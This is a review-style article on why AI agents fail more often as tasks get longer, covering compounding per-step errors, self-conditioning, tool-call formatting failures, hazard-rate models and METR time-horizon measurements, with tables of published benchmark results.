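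The split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the hardest token of each answer. They did find a minimum capacity; for example, no run with fewer than three layers succeeded on the longer sums. But that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated the threshold.

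Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in real language models. They reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different ways and retrained each version on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the text, one group of models scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format, while the other group scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the format every time from the same mixture. The researchers retrained the last layers as a substitute for training from scratch, and they did not test large models.

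These results reconcile parts of both accounts. Each finished model may either have a skill or lack it, while the chance that a training run produces the skill rises smoothly with scale. The product rule could then apply to skills as well as steps. If a task needs ten skills and a training run has a 90% chance of producing each one independently, about 35% of runs produce a model with all ten. Nobody has shown that agents' skills are independent, but the example shows how luck in training could change the model size at which a threshold appears.

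### Models that cannot call a tool

The simplest example of a true floor is a model that cannot produce a valid tool call. A scaffold can act on a model's output only if it finds a call in the expected format, usually JSON, that names an existing tool and gives its arguments. A model that almost never writes such a call has a per-step reliability near zero on any step that needs a tool. Shortening the task does not help this model, although it does help a model whose errors compound over many steps.

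Size alone does not determine whether a model is below this floor. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) gave five models with fewer than 2 billion parameters 100 requests that named the tool and every argument, so the models only had to format them correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded on 75% or 79% of requests, depending on how output words were selected, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B on 72% or 32%. Phi-1.5 never succeeded, and Pythia-1.4B and TinyLlama-1.1B succeeded on at most 7%, although all three are more than twice the size of the smaller Qwen model. The comparison mixes models with and without chat training, and their training data differed greatly.

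Of the 732 failures, 688 occurred because the program could not recover any valid JSON. The scaffold mattered just as much, since a strict program could have read only 5 of the 1,000 responses, while one that stripped surrounding text found 268 correct calls. One setting of Qwen2.5-1.5B handled every calculation, email and to-do request correctly but failed all 20 weather requests because of formatting, so a model can be below the floor for one tool and far above it for others.

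*When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) compares compressed models from the Qwen2.5 family on matching invoices to database records, which takes about eight or nine steps when it goes well. The table shows each model's overall success and, for the 990 tasks that began with an invoice image, how often it failed to make each required call properly.

| Parameters | Tasks completed | No valid call to read the image | No valid database query | No valid database update |
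|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 13.9% | 0 | 0 | 881 |
| 7 billion | 57.3% | 369 | 151 | 30 |
| 14 billion | 96.6% | 0 | 38 | 15 |
| 32 billion | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 72 billion | 95.1% | 0 | 28 | 12 |

The breakdown rules out compounding as the explanation for the smallest model's success rate, because that model made the first two calls almost without error and then failed at the third in 89% of tasks. The next model up usually made the third call but often failed at the earlier ones, so skills did not appear in a fixed order. The success rates alone would fit compounding over 8.5 steps, with per-step reliabilities of about 79% for the smallest model, 94% for the next and 99.6% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The largest model did slightly worse than the second largest.

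Huang and colleagues also read 200 failed runs of the weaker models by hand. In about 68%, the model answered in prose without calling the tool, sometimes inventing the data it should have looked up. The other 32% contained malformed calls, such as a wrong tool name or missing arguments.

### Whether training or fixed formats remove the floor

Training can eliminate many missed tool calls without a larger model. In *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025), a Bulgarian model with 2.6 billion parameters failed to make a required call in 60 of 120 test cases. After further training on tool use, it failed to do so in 12. None of the models produced malformed JSON, with or without the extra training, and the successful models' most common remaining error was a wrong argument.

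Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls more directly. The program that runs the model blocks any token that would break the required format. This can guarantee valid syntax, but the call can still have the wrong tool or the wrong values. It also doesn't help if the model doesn't attempt a call, unless the scaffold requires one at every turn.

A scaffold can also carry out the action that a faulty call evidently refers to, instead of rejecting the call. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compared the two policies after merging several tools into one. Carrying out the action raised success by 15 percentage points for Qwen2.5-14B and by 69 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The models often chose the right action but called the tool by its old name, so much of their apparent incompetence came from the interface. In some other variants, rejecting the call and letting the model retry worked better.

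Stronger models can also have trouble with formats. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which uses unfamiliar tools, GPT-5 repeatedly made calls in the wrong format, while the other models almost never did. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that on tasks with several functions, models in dedicated function-calling modes made about 77.5 incorrect calls on average, compared with 21 for models given ordinary text prompts.

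How much a fixed format would improve a model's reliability depends on how often the content of its calls is right. In one setting of Shahriar and Mastoi's test, Qwen2.5-1.5B got the content right in 79 of its 83 readable calls, and Qwen2.5-0.5B in 32 of 54. If constrained decoding made every call readable and the content were right as often as it was in those calls, the models' reliability per call would be about 95% and 59%. The larger model would then complete a task of ten such calls 61% of the time, and the smaller one about once in 200 attempts.

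## Step-by-step measurements of language-model agents

Testing the product rule requires tasks whose steps an observer can count and check. Sinha and colleagues designed one that requires no planning or factual recall, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter English words. In every turn, the user names one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result.

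The researchers tested seven open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its per-step reliability were constant, it would be at most about 95.5%. At 99%, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

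Most of these models would have scored about the same on a single-step test, yet the larger ones lasted many more turns. This supports the view that compounding produces the competence threshold, since most of the weaker models could do the only kind of step the task required. However, the models' per-turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, so a single value of p does not describe them.

### Self-conditioning

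Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with more errors.

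Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors in it rose.

Self-conditioning can't explain why so few runs finish without a mistake, because a model has no errors of its own to imitate before its first one. The share of flawless runs therefore depends only on the model's accuracy at each step when all earlier steps were correct. Self-conditioning affects what happens after the first error, including how much partial credit a failed run gets and how likely the agent is to recover on a task that allows mistakes.

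Thinking models did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of the likeliest text. They also note that the software removes the models' earlier chains of thought from the conversation, which may weaken the influence of past turns. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect. When told to recheck their earlier totals, Gemma 3 models did better at first but used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new mistakes while doing it.

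Later studies suggest that the problem is harder to eliminate on other tasks. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20%. The new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors, even after the models received outside feedback or successfully checked the earlier work. The two findings are compatible, because models probably copy a failed attempt at the same problem more readily than a wrong total from an earlier turn.

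*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested whether models resist such errors on problems they can normally solve. It compared how often each model solved each of a set of spatial puzzles with and without two earlier wrong answers in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, the two rates had a correlation of only 0.13, so its success on a puzzle without the wrong answers barely predicted its success with them. The paper draws the same conclusion for models in general, but the correlations were higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73). Those two models mostly did best on the same puzzles in both conditions, though their success rates could still have dropped sharply on every puzzle.

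Self-conditioning is hard to tell apart from inability in an agent's failures. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, the source of AgentBench's household tasks, resembled self-conditioning, compared with 33% on a shopping benchmark and 20% on GAIA, a set of research questions. But an agent that can't produce the right command to open a drawer will also keep trying the same wrong one, whatever its history contains.

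An agent's mistakes also change its environment. If it deletes the wrong file, the error is in its history and the file is missing from the disk. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the original experiments changed only the text and had no environment. According to the title, removing an error from the history can do harm when its consequences remain, presumably because the agent then has no sign that anything needs fixing.

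### Thousands of steps in one answer

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. Among the thinking models, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

If every step were equally reliable, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 1,940. Both would almost always succeed on a list of 50 words (99.5% and 97.5%). On a list of 2,000, GPT-5 would succeed 81% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 36%.

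These error rates are only rough equivalents, because the test checks only the final total. A model can correct a slip while it is thinking, and it doesn't have to add the numbers in order. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle learn to add a whole list in parallel, without separate steps. They therefore repeated the test with small matrices to multiply, which is harder to do in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and thinking helped substantially, as it had with addition.

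The scores date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published results for newer models on the same task. They also can't be compared directly with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns, because they are based on an 80% success rate for a single answer rather than a 50% success rate over a conversation.

### Measuring the hazard rate directly

The share of runs still free of errors falls over time whether the hazard rate is constant or rising. To separate these cases, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) counted each kind of error only in runs that had not yet made one of that kind. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed 400 records in sequence. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to flag a duplicate instead.

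The model's error rates differed greatly across the three parts of this job. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps over 20 runs. Errors in handling the current record, such as a wrong sum, stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. But errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of each run to 1.1% in the second. Only one of the 20 runs finished without a duplicate error, whereas about nine would have if the rate had stayed at 0.19%.

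The rise came from changes in the task as well as in the model's surroundings. Codes that repeated after 150 or 300 records could do so only late in the run, and the model missed many of them. It did no worse late in the run on codes that repeated after 5 or 40 records, missing 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. False alarms also increased, from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740, as the model had more codes to tell apart. An agent's work often gets harder in the same way, because each step adds something that later steps may depend on. These rates come from a small model and are weak evidence about stronger ones. Serval also ran larger Qwen3 models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, and both had a lower hazard rate for duplicates.

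In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) also argue that errors become more frequent with depth. They gave twelve models puzzles that involve turning one arrangement into another through a sequence of moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles whose shortest solution took 10 moves and 34% of those that took 30. If its error rate per move had been constant, it would have solved 47% of the 30-move puzzles. Beyond 50 moves, it solved fewer than 10%.

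Their formula adds a term to the error rate that grows steadily with each move:

ε(d) = ε₀ + c·d

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, d is the number of moves so far and c is the increase per move. Adding up the errors over n moves gives

S ≤ exp(−n·ε₀ − c·n(n + 1)/2)

With c at 0.1 percentage points, the value Guo and colleagues use for GPT-4o, and ε₀ at 1.9%, this limit is 78% at 10 moves, 36% at 30 and 11% at 50, close to what they measured. But the models had to find the solution as well as carry it out, and longer solutions are harder to find. Guo and colleagues estimated the error rates from the overall results, not from single moves, so the good fit can't show whether the model became less reliable as it went on or the longer puzzles were harder. The models reached 76% to 94% when they could hand the work to a program, and 17% to 42% when they couldn't.

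### A test of the product rule on nine models

One wrong step can also make later, correct steps look wrong. Serval added 10 to the count in the model's history, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the false number, so every later count was wrong even though the model added one correctly each time. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) found errors of this kind, which it calls cascade errors, in agents that keep running sums. A grader who checks each addition would record only the first error, rather than the long series found by comparing each total with the true one.

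This affects how to read the results of *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), in which Mittal set out to test the product rule on agents. Mittal ran nine models, most of them from 2024, on four artificial tasks with 2 to 32 steps, and analysed 10,664 runs. In three of the tasks, the model received a series of instructions to update account balances, follow a variable through reassignments or edit a short string. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link.

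For each model and task, Mittal compared three shapes of decline: the geometric one that p^n predicts, a straight line, and a sudden drop at some length. The geometric shape fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations, but it was the best of only three candidates and often fits the tool task badly. The table shows results for five models. The last column is the square of the success rate at 8 steps, which is the rate p^n predicts at 16 steps.

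| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% | 2% |

The three largest models maintained their performance for more steps than a constant p would allow and then declined more steeply, as Raju and Netrapalli's formula for accumulating errors predicts. Testing Qwen2.5-72B only up to 8 steps would have given little warning of its result at 16.

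Mittal's text doesn't always match this table. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models had perfect or near-perfect success at two steps, but the table shows seven. Mittal also writes that every model collapses by 16 steps, but Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 steps than at 4, and the smallest model scored zero from the start. All the success rates are close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 15 attempts, so Qwen2.5-7B's recovery from one success to five may be chance.

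Mittal also reports that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last, and concludes that the hazard rate rises. But these figures include runs that had already gone wrong, and Mittal notes that agents rarely recovered. Suppose an agent has a 97% chance of getting each step right until its first error, and gets every later step wrong. Over 32 steps, it gets an average of 85% of the first ten right and 43% of the last ten, although its hazard rate never changes.

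Mittal found that the first error tended to come about a third of the way through a run. A constant hazard rate would put the average first error there if agents made about two errors per run, so the timing doesn't show whether the rate changes during a run. Some of the errors were failures to follow the required format. In 21% of runs, the agent produced at least one turn that the program could not read as a valid action, and this was more common on longer tasks.

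### How an average of 0.61 becomes 42%

Mittal's projections for existing benchmarks seem to contradict the formula behind them. Mittal projects 42% success on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks from a mean per-step reliability of 0.61. But 0.61 to the 8th power is about 2%, and 0.61 to the 100th power is practically zero.

Mittal probably applied the formula to each combination of model and task and then averaged the results. Reliability varied so much between combinations that this gives a very different answer from applying the formula to the mean reliability. The table compares Mittal's projections with those for an invented mixture that also has a mean of 61%, in which a quarter of the combinations have a reliability of 99.9%, a quarter 95% and half 24.5%.

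| Steps | 0.61 raised to that power | Invented mixture | Mittal's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 41% | 42% |
| 15 | under 0.1% | 36% | 36% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 33% | 33% |
| 30 | under 0.01% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 23% | 24% |

Other mixtures would fit as well, but the example shows that averaging alone could produce figures like Mittal's. Averaging also makes such figures hard to use, because no agent in the mixture has a 23% chance of completing a 100-step task. Nearly all the success at that length comes from the most reliable quarter of agents, and the rest almost never succeed.

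Mittal's pooled results show the same effect. Under the product rule, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, which lowers the log-odds of success by at least 0.69. Mittal's fitted curve for the three tasks with instructions falls by only 0.44 per doubling, which is slower than the product rule predicts for any single value of p.

### Step count against context length

Longer tasks also produce longer conversations, so either could cause a fall in success. Mittal tried to separate the two effects by presenting the same operations in three ways. In the ordinary version, the model received one instruction per turn and saw the whole conversation. The second version kept the number of turns but showed the model only recent turns and a summary of the current state. The third put all the instructions into one message.

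The ordinary version worked best at every length. Success fell fastest with the shortened history, by 0.69 per doubling on the same scale. The single-message version started lower but declined at about the ordinary rate (0.40). Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the context.

The experiment doesn't fully support this. Shortening the history also removes information the model may need, which could make it do worse even if long contexts also cause errors. The single-message version doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps either, because a message with more instructions is also longer.

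Sinha and colleagues got the opposite result when they let Gemma 3 12B see only the most recent turns. The model kept going for longer as they made the window smaller. In their task, the last total contains everything the model needs from the past. But in one test from *Dude, Where's My State?*, the seventh step required the results of steps 1 and 5, and only the result of step 5 was still in the context. Agents facing such gaps often carried on with an invalid substitute, sometimes after acknowledging that a value was missing. Shortening the history therefore helps when old turns contain only distractions and errors, and hurts when later steps depend on them.

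Serval held the number of steps fixed and added text. When a block of irrelevant text preceded each record, the count was wrong in all 20 runs, compared with none without the added text. Accuracy on the current record did not change noticeably. The extra text made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100, and a shorter block listing the codes seen so far made the count even worse. Total length is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and the number of steps can't be, because it was the same in every version.

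### Longer tasks in human time

The product rule is harder to test when tasks are measured by the time a person needs. *Beyond pass@1* argues that the success rates of its ten models fall faster than p^n predicts as tasks get longer. Its four groups of tasks take a person up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. For the comparison with p^n, it treats medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long.

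The claim is based on two examples. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so the formula predicts 33% for the long ones, but the model completed only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of the short tasks and 12.1% of the medium ones, against a prediction of 28.6%. The averages do not show the same pattern. The table extends the paper's doubling to the longest tasks and shows two ways of predicting the average.

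| Tasks | Assumed length | Average short-task success, raised to that power | Formula applied to each model, then averaged | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 76.3% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Medium | 2 | 58% | 62% | 59.8% |
| Long | 4 | 34% | 46% | 50.5% |
| Very long | 8 | 11% | 29% | 52.1% |

The third column is misleading because the models differ greatly, as with Mittal's 0.61. The fairer prediction in the fourth column is slightly too high for medium tasks, slightly too low for long ones and far too low for very long ones. On long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than the formula predicted. The exceptions were Qwen3 30B and, by about two percentage points, GLM-4.5 Air. On very long tasks, all ten did better than predicted.

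This doesn't prove that agents' errors become rarer, because human time is a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. According to the paper, among tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes, document tasks may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks need 15 to 25. Partial-credit scores on document tasks hardly changed from the shortest group to the longest (0.74 to 0.71), but those on software tasks fell by about half (0.90 to 0.44). The average combines tasks whose step counts grow with human time at very different rates.

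The paper's other evidence for correlated errors has a simpler explanation. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% of its runs on very long ones. Failures that early can hardly come from a long build-up of errors, so the longer tasks were probably harder from the start. The program also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, which would affect long tasks most.

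### When a longer task brings new kinds of step

Researchers can avoid comparing unrelated tasks by lengthening the same ones. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, did this with a benchmark called HORIZON, which adds steps to simple tasks or joins several together. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. Success dropped sharply in all four settings once the tasks combined more than a few parts, but the drop came earlier for web tasks than for database and operating-system tasks.

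The robot tasks show the steepest decline. The table gives the results at four increasing lengths.

| Model | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

A constant per-step reliability could explain the first drop only if the second group of tasks were about 12 times as long as the first for GPT-5-mini and 36 times as long for Claude 4 Sonnet. These multiples are rough, since the percentages suggest only 27 attempts at each length, but joining a few subtasks doesn't lengthen a task that much.

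The longer robot tasks also require skills that the shorter ones don't test. In one published plan, the arm reached for a second cube while still holding the first, a mistake that can't occur in a task with one cube. The model also had to write the whole plan in advance and received no feedback while the robot carried it out, so it couldn't detect a dropped cube. Part of the collapse may therefore be due to this setup and not apply to agents that can observe the results of their actions as they work.

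The decline that Wang and colleagues measured on web and operating-system tasks may be exaggerated because they kept only tasks on which GPT-5-mini had scored 100% in a first run. Some of these successes would have been lucky. If a model completes each of two tasks 80% of the time, it should complete both only 64% of the time. But if it happened to pass both in the first run, its success rate would appear to fall from 100% to 64%.

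The researchers attribute many of the failures to planning and memory, and doubt that larger models alone will fix them. One web agent had to report the total of a cancelled order. It found the right figure, $365.42, but wrote that it would report it after visiting the video games page, and left. It had already left the same page this way, and it continued until the 60-step limit. Per-step reliability is hard to define for such a run because there may be no single click that is obviously an error.

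### Current models and the number of steps

Stronger models can also finish in fewer steps, so n depends partly on the agent. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests recent models on long tasks in a computer terminal, some of which require rebuilding a piece of software. GPT-6 Astra solved these in a median of 37 steps, compared with 67 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first 40 steps of longer runs, 28% of GPT-6 Astra's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if both models were 99% reliable at every step, a 37-step run would succeed 69% of the time and a 67-step run 51%. Each median covers only the tasks that model solved, so the two sets of tasks may differ somewhat.

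Long tasks remain difficult for these models. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32 of the 77 tasks (41.6%), and several middling models earned far more partial credit than their pass rates suggest. The results don't include step-by-step measurements of hazard rates for current frontier models, so they can't show whether the failures come from small risks at many steps or from a few hard steps.

More steps can also raise success. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% on the hard tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. Its efficiency score was about the same at both limits. The extra steps gave the agent time to finish its search, although under the product rule each one is another chance to fail. The agent still wasted steps in some runs. When planning a birthday weekend in New York, it used 140 steps to compare hotel prices and never wrote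 the itinerary.

### Which way the product rule errs

Whether p^n overestimates or underestimates success depends largely on how p is estimated. If p comes from the first few steps, the formula overestimates success on long runs, because later steps are often harder and models handle a long history less well. This happened with Qwen3-32B's running sum, Serval's duplicates and the robot plans. If p is an average over different models or tasks, as in Mittal's projections, the formula underestimates success, because the most reliable combinations keep succeeding long after the others have failed. Treating errors in unnecessary or recoverable steps as fatal also leads to underestimates.

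A rising hazard rate makes the competence threshold sharper. Suppose the hazard rate starts near zero and grows steadily with each step, so that doubling the length of a task quadruples the expected number of errors. Success then falls from 90% to 10% when the task becomes about 4.7 times as long, compared with 22 times as long under a constant hazard rate.

But if a better model reduces the error rate at every step by the same factor, raising its success on a fixed task from 10% to 90% still requires cutting errors 22-fold, so success rises no more steeply with model ability than before. Halving all the error rates makes the feasible task only about 1.4 times as long, rather than twice. A steep collapse on longer tasks is therefore poor evidence that a slightly better model would suddenly succeed.

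## Success against task length in real work

In real work, nobody knows in advance how many steps an agent will need, so researchers usually measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If errors compound over software projects as they do over running sums, success should fall along a predictable curve as tasks take people longer.

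### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

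The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve to each model's results. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry gives a formula that is equivalent to

S = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working. When agents succeed at a task, they usually finish several times faster than a person would, partly because they take fewer actions.

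METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 50% and 80% horizons had both been doubling every seven months. By November 2026, the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. That month, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

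The 27-hour figure describes work that a program can grade. The November update also included work that calls for judgement, and the models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

### A constant risk of failure per minute

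Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that a single number could describe each agent's results. On this model, the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, so its hazard rate is constant and success falls exponentially:

S = exp(−λt)

The 50% time horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, fairly close to the 15 minutes METR found.

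This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, and that failing any one of them means failing the task. This would also mean that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. The model explains why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

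Ord compared the curves by eye and called for a proper statistical test. The exponential curve fitted some models' results better than METR's curve and others worse, but it needed only one adjustable number instead of two.

People's results did not fit a constant hazard. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would predict only 0.4% success. Ord mistakenly gives this prediction as 6.25%, so the gap between people's results and the prediction is much wider than the paper suggests.

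### Evidence for a falling hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard extension of the exponential:

S = exp(−(λt)^k)

The extra number, k, sets how the hazard changes with length. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) reports that k was significantly below 1 for every model, which convinced Ord to abandon the constant hazard. Most values were around 0.6, with little change from older models to newer ones, and the value for people was about 0.37. Models had improved mainly through a lower λ, which reduces the hazard at every length.

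The table shows what these values mean for three workers who all have a 50% horizon of two hours.

| | 15-minute tasks | 2-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Typical agent (k = 0.6) | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 73% | 50% | 22% |

A low k therefore helps on long tasks and hurts on short ones. The 22% also agrees with what METR saw in people at eight times their 50% horizon.

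Two published horizons are enough to estimate k for a single model. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes, so a constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The reported figure was 25 minutes, as the LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when the results came out. Under the Weibull formula, (λt)^k is 0.693 at 50% success and 0.223 at 80%, a ratio of 3.1. The ratio of the two horizons is 137/25 = 5.48, so k = ln(3.1) / ln(5.48), or about 0.67.

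This value is uncertain. Until March 2026, a bug in METR's fitting program made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted the same kind of curve to METR's original data with a different procedure and found a slope β of 1.11 for GPT-5. That would put the 80% horizon at 39 minutes and k at about 0.91, which is close to a constant hazard.

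Occasional failures on very easy tasks also lower k. Barry gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. When Barry changed all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the 80% horizon rose to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the program could fit a much steeper curve without those failures. By the same calculation as for GPT-5, k rises from about 0.49 to at least 0.75.

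If a fixed share of runs fail regardless of task length, that alone could account for much of the gap. Suppose 10% of runs fail for reasons such as a faulty task or a misread instruction, and the rest face a constant hazard. The 80% horizon would then be 20% of the 50% horizon instead of 32%, which corresponds to a k of about 0.7. The hazard would still be constant as the agent works, but even the shortest tasks would carry the small initial risk.

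### OpenAI's own research tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how coding agents affect its research, estimates how often its agents finish messier work for the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the figures count tasks that agents completed without human intervention, and task length is the estimated effort a person would need.

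In October 2026, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Tasks of four to eight hours are about twice as long, so if the hazard were constant, agents would complete 0.46 squared, or 21%, of them. The table compares this prediction with the estimates for October and March.

| | 2–4 hours | 4–8 hours, predicted | 4–8 hours, estimated | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
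| March 2026 | 23% | 5% | 13% | 0.47 |
| October 2026 | 46% | 21% | 35% | 0.44 |

In both months, success fell much more slowly with task length than it would under a constant hazard. k stayed nearly constant, which also fits Ord's observation that progress comes from a lower λ. The expected number of errors per task, −ln S, roughly halved in both bands from March to October.

Selection may explain part of the slow decline. Researchers probably give an agent an eight-hour task only when it looks suitable, whereas they may try almost anything that takes two hours. Agents also did much better at checking training runs than at writing code to run finished models. Watching a training run can take a person many hours but require few difficult decisions, so if such jobs make up more of the longer band, they would raise its success rate.

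A Weibull curve through the two October figures crosses 50% success at about 2.3 hours, roughly a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. This gap is smaller than the 33-fold gap Naam calculated at 80% success. METR expects such differences, because agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR's time horizons also represent what a newly hired person could do, and an experienced employee who knows the project would need less time.

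The rate of progress agrees much better with METR's. The same calculation for March gives a horizon of about 37 minutes, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months, compared with METR's 3.6. The close match may be partly luck, because the March horizon is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data and the mix of work changed between the two months.

Other kinds of work may not fit the method. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the original paper, writes in a note for METR that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. The price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

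### How hazard can rise within a task but fall across tasks

METR's data and the step-by-step experiments measure different things, so the falling hazard in METR's data doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments. In those experiments, longer runs often made agents less reliable, and models that had made mistakes tended to make more. Serval followed the same job from the first record to the last, while METR compares success on 30-minute tasks with success on different tasks that take two hours.

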